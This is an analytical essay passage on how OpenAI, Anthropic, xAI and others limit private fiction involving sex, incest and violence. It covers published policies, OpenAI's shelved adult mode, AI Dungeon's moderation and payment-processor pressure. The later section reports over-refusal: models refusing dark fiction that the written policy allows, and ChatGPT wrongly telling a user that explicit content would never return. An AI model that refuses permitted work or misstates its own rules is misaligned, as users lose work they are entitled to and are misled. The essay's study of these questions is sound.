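OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how its models should behave. The October 2025 version completely prohibited only sexual content involving minors, "whether fictional or real" (OpenAI, 2025). If asked for a sexual story about a high-school freshman and a teacher, the model should refuse, but it could offer a story about the psychological and legal consequences, without sexual detail.

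Under a separate rule, models were not to produce erotica or extreme gore except in contexts where it was appropriate, which could include creative work. Another rule barred them from giving detailed, usable instructions for serious crimes, even for a story. Models were to refuse only when OpenAI's rules required it. OpenAI also listed protecting itself from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals.

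OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec, publishing the current version on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI says it has reorganized the document around five values, including minimizing harm and supporting human agency. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. He quotes a warning that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants is "risking paternalism or worse".

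OpenAI generally disclaims moralism. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), it says it does not want to rule on broad moral questions. When it introduced an earlier version of the Model Spec in February 2025, it said no idea should be off limits for discussion unless it causes significant harm to the user or others. But that exception leaves room for paternalism because it includes harm to the user.

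OpenAI's usage policies, which bind users rather than models, took effect in their current form on November 20, 2026. Under a heading about everyone's right to safety, they forbid using its services for "sexual violence or non-consensual intimate content". That plainly describes the neighbor story. It is less clear whether the ban covers a novel in which a character survives a rape, because the policies do not mention fiction.

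Anthropic is stricter about sex. It says its policy exists to prevent "real-world harm", but it bans all sexually explicit content, including any depiction of sex acts, and gives no separate reason. The same list bans depicting incest, which read literally could cover *Oedipus Rex*, though the ban appears under a heading about explicit content, which suggests a narrower meaning. An older Anthropic policy banned "pornographic content", which left more room for a love scene in a serious novel. Anthropic also forbids users to "promote, trivialize, or glorify" graphic violence. A murder story with an unrepentant narrator doesn't necessarily do this, but a cautious reviewer might think it does.

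Anthropic's constitution, which was published in January 2026 and describes the character and values the company wants Claude to have, is more permissive toward fiction. It treats refusing to engage with clear fiction as a fault, and includes creative expression among the things Claude should weigh. Under it, Claude should imagine the whole range of people who might send the same message. Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, while others are fine even if most senders have bad intentions, because little harm could follow. This closely resembles how Feinberg weighs risk. But the constitution also lets Claude act as a "conscientious objector", which allows refusals on moral grounds.

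xAI, which makes the Grok models, has been much more permissive. Instructions for Grok that it published in 2025 placed "no restrictions" on fictional adult sexual content with dark or violent themes. That would allow the incest story and the murder story, but not the invented-child story. Grok also shows why permissiveness about fiction needs to stop short of real people. As Thurrott's *OpenAI is No Longer Working on 'Adult Mode' for ChatGPT* recalls, people used it to "nudify" pictures of real people, including children.

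### OpenAI's adult mode

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults under a principle he called "treat adult users like adults". He defended the plan by saying that OpenAI was not the world's "moral police" (Fortune, 2025). His argument is Millian, and the plan would have made explicit versions of at least some private stories available on the best-known AI service.

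OpenAI delayed the feature twice and shelved it in March 2026 after staff, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). TechSpot reported that OpenAI confirmed the decision and said it was concentrating on other products. OpenAI also said it wanted to study the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding what to do, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026). In September, Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date and that the existing limits on erotic content remained.

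None of OpenAI's stated reasons is that erotica is wrong. The concern about attachment is paternalistic when the user is an adult, and it applies better to a companion that tells the user it loves him than to a story about two invented people. Thurrott quotes the Financial Times as also reporting fears that minors would see sexual content. That is a concern about harm to others, but it depends on how well the company can tell adults from children.

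In August 2026, OpenAI launched a version of ChatGPT with tighter limits on violence and explicit content for users it identifies as 13 to 17. Elgan (2026), in *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, takes this as an admission that the company knowingly gives adults a harmful product. But bookshops and cinemas also treat adults and children differently, and that doesn't show that violent films harm the adults who watch them.

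| Company and rule | Reason it gives | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: no sexual content about minors, even in fiction | Young people deserve special protection | Harm to others |
| OpenAI: no usable instructions for serious crimes | They could hurt people or damage property | Harm to others |
| OpenAI: no sexual violence or non-consensual intimate content | Everyone has a right to safety | Harm to others, though a private text may cause none |
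| OpenAI: adult mode on hold | It wants to study explicit chats and attachment first | Mainly paternalism |
| OpenAI: adult mode on hold | It is concentrating on other products | Business |
| Anthropic: no glorifying of graphic violence | Listed as cruel, abusive or psychologically harmful | Harm, perhaps with some moralism |
| Anthropic: no explicit sex, with incest named | Only the policy's general aim of preventing real-world harm | Harm in name, with no link explained |

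The companies rarely cite offense, as we would expect when the only reader asked for the text. They mention legal risk and reputation only as general aims, though these may well explain some rules that the companies justify by pointing to harm. A company may have a good reason for a rule even if it gives no specific one, so the gap in the last row is not evidence of hidden moralism.

### Human readers in AI Dungeon

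AI companies faced the conflict over private fiction before ChatGPT existed. AI Dungeon, a text game run by the startup Latitude, used OpenAI's models to continue whatever story the player began. In 2021 OpenAI found through monitoring that some players were generating sexual stories about children, and it asked Latitude to act. That April Latitude introduced a filter and told players that its staff might read stories the filter flagged, including unpublished ones. It said it would still allow violent stories and stories about sex between consenting adults.

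Many players were furious, and some canceled their subscriptions. Players also complained that the filter flagged ordinary phrases such as "8-year-old laptop". Around the time they learned that employees might read their private writing, a security researcher revealed a flaw that had exposed players' unpublished stories, so strangers might have been able to read them too.

Players objected separately to Latitude's refusal to generate sexual stories about children and to its human review of private stories. The refusal is easy to defend, because a company can reasonably decline to produce such material even if the evidence that it leads to abuse is uncertain. Human review was harder to defend. It let people read private stories against the players' wishes, and because the filter made mistakes, this could happen even to players who had not written sexual stories about children.

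In August Latitude said it would still stop the AI from generating certain content, but would no longer have people moderate unpublished single-player stories, which ended most of the surveillance. Meanwhile, some former players had helped to start a rival, NovelAI, which encrypted users' stories. That players could leave for a rival may be part of the reason Latitude listened to them.

### When the payment company decides

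In July 2025 Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, asked payment companies to stop processing payments for game stores that sold games about rape, incest and child abuse. Valve, which runs the game store Steam, removed many adult games and added a rule against content that might break the standards of payment processors, card networks or banks. A smaller store, itch.io, hid all its adult games from search while it reviewed them, including many that had nothing to do with the complaint.

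Mastercard then said that it had not evaluated any game or required restrictions, and that it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve replied that payment processors had cited a Mastercard rule against transactions that could damage Mastercard's brand. One example in the rule is material that is "patently offensive and lacks serious artistic value". This is a shortened version of the American obscenity test, but Mastercard applies it at its own discretion, without a jury.

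The campaigners mainly argued that such games cause harm by encouraging men to abuse women. The stores removed the games to keep their payment services, and the processors cited a rule about reputation. A developer who wanted to show that his game was harmless therefore had nobody to persuade, because the campaigners had no power over the store and the store's reason for removing the game did not depend on whether it was dangerous.

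These games had many players, but the same pressure could affect fiction with one reader, because most hosted services take card payments. A company that fears losing card payments might refuse the incest story even if none of its staff objected to it. Its refusal would be more like Mill's social pressure, enforced by a few payment companies, than like a writer's choice. If officials threatened those companies into acting, the restriction would partly be the state's. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing speech on the government's behalf.

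### What models actually refuse

We can't tell from the published rules how often models follow them. Guo and Wolfe (2026), at OpenAI, tested how well models follow the Model Spec, and later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s. The test covers topics ranging from honesty to conflicting instructions, so a model could score well overall and still wrongly refuse many requests for dark fiction.

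In a small 2025 comparison, Huiqian Lai, a doctoral student at Syracuse University, asked four models to take part in sexual role-play at different levels of explicitness and found large differences between companies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused every request, while DeepSeek-V3 sometimes refused at first and then wrote detailed scenes. Newer models have replaced all four, but the comparison shows that companies' models did not uniformly refuse sexual role-play at the time.

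Some users complain that models refuse stories the written policy allows. In *OpenAI: The Policy Says Yes. The Model Says No*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user reports that ChatGPT, when asked about the planned adult mode, said it would never allow explicit content again. Altman had announced the opposite. A model can be wrong about its own company's rules, so users need another place to read the company's real reasons.

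Researchers could measure refusals of dark fiction by sending pairs of requests that differ in one respect, such as whether two lovers are cousins or colleagues. They would need many pairs, because even if a model refused 10 of 100 requests in one group and 20 of 100 in the other, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from almost zero to about 20 percentage points. They could then compare the refusals with the company's written policy. If the model often refused murder stories that the policy allows, either the training had gone wrong or the company had a rule it had not published.

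### A policy for two of the stories

A general-purpose provider should write the *murder story* for adults. The narrator's lack of remorse is no reason to refuse, and the model can leave out any method that would work in real life. The company could publish this rule:

> We write murder stories for adults, including stories narrated by killers who feel no remorse. We leave out methods that would work in real life, because some readers might use them.

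The restriction is based on harm to others and is about as narrow as that ground allows. The company doesn't need to close anyone's account or send the story to a reviewer.

The *incest story* is harder because the argument from harm is so weak. There is no good reason to refuse a story in which two adult relatives fall in love and their family finds out, if the sex takes place off the page. An explicit version carries some legal risk on a hosted service, as the American obscenity cases and the AlienChat convictions show. A company that writes no explicit sex at all can therefore say:

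> We write stories about relationships between adult relatives, but we do not describe sex in any story. We leave such scenes out because of obscenity laws and because we do not want to sell erotica. We do not claim that they make readers dangerous.

This rule is based on legal risk and the company's choice of what to sell. Applying it doesn't imply that the user has done anything wrong, and he can still write the missing scene himself. But it also stops a serious novelist from getting help with an explicit scene that no court would call obscene. A company could reduce this problem by editing such scenes when the user has written them.

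A company that writes explicit sex between unrelated adults but not between adult relatives needs a further reason. It might think that a jury is more likely to find incest patently offensive, or that its payment company will object. If the real reason is that its managers think it is wrong to produce such scenes for pleasure, they should say so rather than imply a danger they have no evidence of. Anyone who asked the fifth question in the test for disguised moralism, whether the restriction fits the harm, would quickly see the pretense.

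I think a moral reason is enough for one company among several to refuse, as it would be for a novelist. Refusing for moral reasons becomes less acceptable as the alternatives disappear, because users then have to live by the morality of managers they had no part in choosing. If one company controlled every model able to write a decent story, it should write the incest story wherever that was legal, and let staff who objected work on something else.
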